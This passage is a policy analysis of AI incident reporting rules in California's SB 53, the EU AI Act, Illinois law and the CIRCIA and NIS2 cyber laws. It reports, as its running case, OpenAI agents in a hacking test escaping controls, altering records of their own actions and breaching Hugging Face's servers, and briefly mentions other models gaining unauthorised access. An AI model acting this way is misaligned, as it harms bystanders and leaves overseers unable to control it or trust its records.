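"High-risk" systems in the EU are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for these systems, in many cases to as late as December 2027. A postponement would in practice also delay most Article 73 reports, since that duty covers only high-risk systems. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has a separate timetable, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

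Illinois adds two requirements that matter for the quality of records. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must get independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. They must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, update the employee who raised a concern every month, and send officers and directors a quarterly summary.

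The channel is aimed at the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for incidents did not. A quarterly summary could easily have come too late, because the breach of Hugging Face happened only about seven weeks after the team's discovery in late May. The audits could matter more in the long run. If auditors read a developer's incident records, they would do roughly what Grispos did at the financial company, though the developer might not publish their findings.

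### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

California held a legislative hearing on the breach on 10 August 2026. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Most of the definition clearly doesn't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes much closer to applying, since OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls and some altered the records of their own actions.

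The wording of the law that Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Mission Local's summary, which says the law covers certain incidents "outside of an evaluation", would exclude a breach that began in any test. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so under the quoted wording the state must either read the exclusion broadly or judge that the agents' deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Either is defensible, but so is the opposite view, especially as the agents had just shown that they could break into another company without anyone's permission.

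A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

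State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed it at the time but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Newsom's office says SB 53 was always meant to change as threats did.

California would not have learned much about this breach under a lower threshold, though. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. The company had already told the public by then, and its detailed technical report came out three weeks after the deadline.

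### What California receives

The text of SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the state's reporting system to include four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The required items don't include the cause, the harm or the remedy. A company may put them in its short statement, but it could probably comply with a couple of sentences that leave them out. For the Hugging Face breach, it could have written that agents in a test had escaped onto the internet and entered another company's servers. That would be true and would fill in the third item, but it wouldn't help someone trying to prevent a similar breach.

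Grispos found the financial company's records incomplete because handlers had left the fields for lessons and preventive actions empty. California's law doesn't require companies to report either, so a company can comply fully and still produce a record that contains less than many of the ones Grispos studied.

The reports are also hard for the public to obtain because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. According to CalMatters (2025), even lawmakers' copies may be redacted.

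From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The report is the only regular way lessons could get back to the industry, but it may not work well when there are few incidents, because they are harder to anonymise. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If one of them loses control of a model and causes an injury, readers will probably guess which one it was from any useful description. The office would have to choose between protecting the company's identity and explaining what happened.

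Neither California nor the EU appears to have published the number of reports it has received so far. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. A total of zero could therefore mean either that no qualifying incident had happened or that companies had not reported one.

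Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that took the Hugging Face breach seriously would presumably mention it in these summaries, though they cover risks in general and need not describe particular incidents.

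### Comparing the forms

Several organisations have designed fuller reports. In 2025, the OECD published 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The same year, Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed standard components for a mandatory reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues compared both with the European Commission's draft templates for reports under the AI Act. The table adds SB 53's requirements.

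| Information | European Commission | OECD | CSET | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection | Timeline of the incident | Timeline of the incident | Date of the incident |
| System | Database ID, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets | Whether it was in internal use |
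| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive root cause to follow | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as human error and misuse | Detailed categories from the start | No field |
| Impact | Type and severity of harm, mainly to users | Type and severity of harm to a wide range of groups | Type and severity, plus how often it happens and whether it can be put right | No field |

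Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission had not defined its three dates. An "end date" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering harm. The financial company's old form had the same defect. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that defines each date and lets the reporter mark it as known, estimated or unknown. This would have been useful for the Nevada entry in the AI Incident Database, whose editors did not know the date of the event.

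Serial numbers and firmware versions suit a physical product, such as a medical scanner, but are less helpful for a chatbot whose developer can change its instructions overnight. The OECD's question about interacting systems would better suit the Hugging Face breach, in which many agents cooperated through shared software. The OECD's wider list of affected groups would also help, because Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a user of OpenAI's agents.

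Causes are the hardest part to get right. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. On Grispos's improved form, handlers usually wrote something about security controls but almost never anything usable. The template by Sidhu and colleagues therefore combines free text with a checklist of possible factors, including the organisation and its policies, the data and the model. Analysts could at least use the checklist to count how often companies blame each factor. But a company that ticks "organisational context" still hasn't explained what happened, such as that nobody passed on a warning.

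The template has no field for lessons or for action to prevent a recurrence. Its end date is the day the system was "restored to normal functioning". So even a form that researchers designed for learning covers an incident only up to recovery. The researchers may have left lessons and prevention to later analysts, who would have many reports to compare. But only the developer knows what it changed, and an analyst who doesn't know this can't check whether the change worked.

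The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to filling this gap. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and most large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed it. Signatories agree to report the chain of events, the model's part in it, what they have done or intend to do in response, and a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. They also agree to report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

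Restarting the service would count as a response, so a response is not necessarily a preventive action. But of the forms compared here, the Code's list is the most likely to capture what a security analyst would want, and companies that write good postmortems already have most of that information.

### Short deadlines and staged reports

A single report cannot serve well as both a warning and an explanation, because an authority may need to know about a dangerous model within hours, while an engineer may need weeks to find out why it was dangerous. If the report is due early, the cause will be missing or wrong, but a later deadline delays the warning until after other people have been hurt.

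Staged reporting deals with this by splitting the report. The first part covers what the company can reasonably know within days, such as which system was involved, what it did and who was affected. The company then sends updates as it learns more, and gives the cause in a final report. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that the authority give each incident an ID so readers can connect later reports to the first.

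Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. Under the Code of Practice, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

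The Hugging Face breach illustrates how this schedule might work, though it is open to argument whether the EU duty covers research models that a company has not released. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 25 July. That report could have named the victim and described the escape from the test. It could hardly have included the finding that most of the agents' messages concerned impossible tasks, which required a long review of the training data and transcripts. OpenAI published that finding on 26 August, 37 days after making the link, so it could easily have met the deadline for the final report.

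California's SB 53 requires an initial report but no follow-up. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report". If a company reported a loss of control on day 15 and found on day 40 that its training had rewarded the behaviour, SB 53 would not require it to report that finding. Legal caution is likely to have the most effect on these optional updates, because they would contain the explanation that a plaintiff wants.

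Even when reporting stages are compulsory, a company can file every update on time and write that nothing has changed, as the Cruise crash showed. Someone at the authority has to notice that a final report doesn't explain the cause and ask for more.

Article 73 also requires the developer to investigate an incident and take corrective action, but the developer may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. This limits the problem Tan and colleagues described, in which hasty repairs destroy evidence. The rule could delay an urgent fix to a dangerous system, but only until the developer has informed the authorities, because it doesn't need their permission.

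### How cyber reporting laws handle the same problem

Security regulators have had longer than AI regulators to work on reporting rules. In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers organisations in areas such as energy, finance and healthcare. They will have to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty starts only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026.

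The EU's equivalent is the NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024. Many were late, so the rules took effect at different times. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must cover the incident's severity, impact and likely root cause, and the measures the organisation has taken or is still taking.

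| | CIRCIA | NIS2 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 72 hours | 24 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Later reports | Compulsory if substantial new information emerges | Compulsory | Optional |
| Cause | The weaknesses exploited and the methods used, where known | Likely root cause | No field |
| What comes back | Quarterly public reports from CISA | Feedback to the organisation, and regular summaries at EU level | Yearly report to the legislature and governor |

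CIRCIA also has two features that would be valuable in AI incident reporting. An organisation that reports an incident must preserve the relevant data, which makes logs less likely to disappear before anyone can study them. The act also keeps the report, and drafts written solely to prepare it, out of evidence and discovery in court. SB 53's reporting section protects reports only from public records requests. A plaintiff suing a developer could still try to obtain the developer's copy, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the statement very short.

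These laws may work less well in practice than their text suggests. NIS2's root cause requirement and CIRCIA's protections don't guarantee that a responder who is busy restoring service will write an accurate account, and a company can describe a cause too generally for anyone to use. But the laws do make somebody responsible for writing about the cause after the repair, whereas the handler at the financial company could close the case without doing so.

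The cyber laws also differ in who must report. They place the duty on the organisation whose systems were attacked, while the AI laws place it on the company that built the model. For the Hugging Face breach, the victim and the developer would file separate accounts if both were covered. This would be an advantage because an authority could check one against the other.

### How much should companies have to report?

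People who favour a narrow duty worry about the number of reports. Each one takes a company time to write and an official time to read, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the burden on authorities is greatest when reports need manual review. AI monitoring also produces many false alarms. Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts flagged millions of them to find four serious incidents. If the law required companies to report everything that looked suspicious, the important reports would be very hard to find.

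A narrow duty may also produce more candid reports. A company can have an experienced engineer write one report a year, but it would probably leave a thousand to a junior employee with a template.

The argument for a wide reporting duty is that by the time an event meets a high threshold, it may be too late to prevent much of the harm. Three of California's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. In the OpenAI case, the best time to involve an outsider was probably 5 July, when responders had found the intruder but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun. SB 53 would not have required a report of that discovery. Dixon and Frase would require reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses.

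Paeth and colleagues argue that some harms look insignificant one at a time but are severe in aggregate. The conversations in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions are a likely example. MultiState says that all three state laws focus on frontier models and the most severe potential harms, so most of the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI would fall outside them, even when somebody died. A single death counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it involves stolen or altered weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk.

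Wider reporting duties raise a counting problem that narrow ones mostly avoid. If one faulty update gives bad advice to 10,000 people, a company might report one incident or 10,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a repeat of the same failure counts as a new incident. Until authorities settle these questions, totals from different companies will not be comparable.

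The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both often have the same long report in mind. A company could investigate the few worst incidents in depth and file a line or two on each near miss, perhaps in a monthly batch, as NHTSA allows for minor crashes. NIS2 takes a related approach and lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. Voluntary reports are unlikely to be enough in AI while they create legal risk and bring the reporter little benefit. A short compulsory list of near misses, protected from use in court, seems more likely to work. Officials could then search the reports for patterns by computer and ask for more detail where they found one.

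### What California may change

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026). He also convened a group of experts and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

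The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

- baseline safety standards set by the state
- independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use
- wider incident reporting
- power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency
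- power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

The announcement does not specify which further incidents companies would have to report or what the reports would contain. A threshold that covered unauthorised access to outside systems would include the Hugging Face breach and most of the similar cases from 2026. The proposals are only recommendations. Those that change companies' duties would need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

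Two recent reports find some merit in the state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. The law is meant to help by producing evidence about the risks. The idea of trusting companies while checking their claims comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law.

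Judged by that purpose, the four required items are a weak spot. They can tell the state that an incident happened, but they provide little evidence about why, and nothing in the reporting section requires anybody to check the statement against a transcript. Singer and colleagues say that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents, and they treat the sorting of incoming reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. (One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which has to make that choice, and another at Anthropic.)

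Incident reports also risk getting less attention than other parts of these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of a consensus among the states and other governments on getting developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A safety framework describes what a company plans to do, but incident records are needed to find out whether the plan worked.

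California could improve its incident reporting form without a new law. SB 53 requires a reporting system "that includes" the four items, which reads like a minimum, so the Office of Emergency Services could probably add fields for the suspected cause, the evidence the company has preserved and the changes it has made. Each field could allow the answer "not yet known". It is less clear whether the office could penalise a company for leaving them blank.
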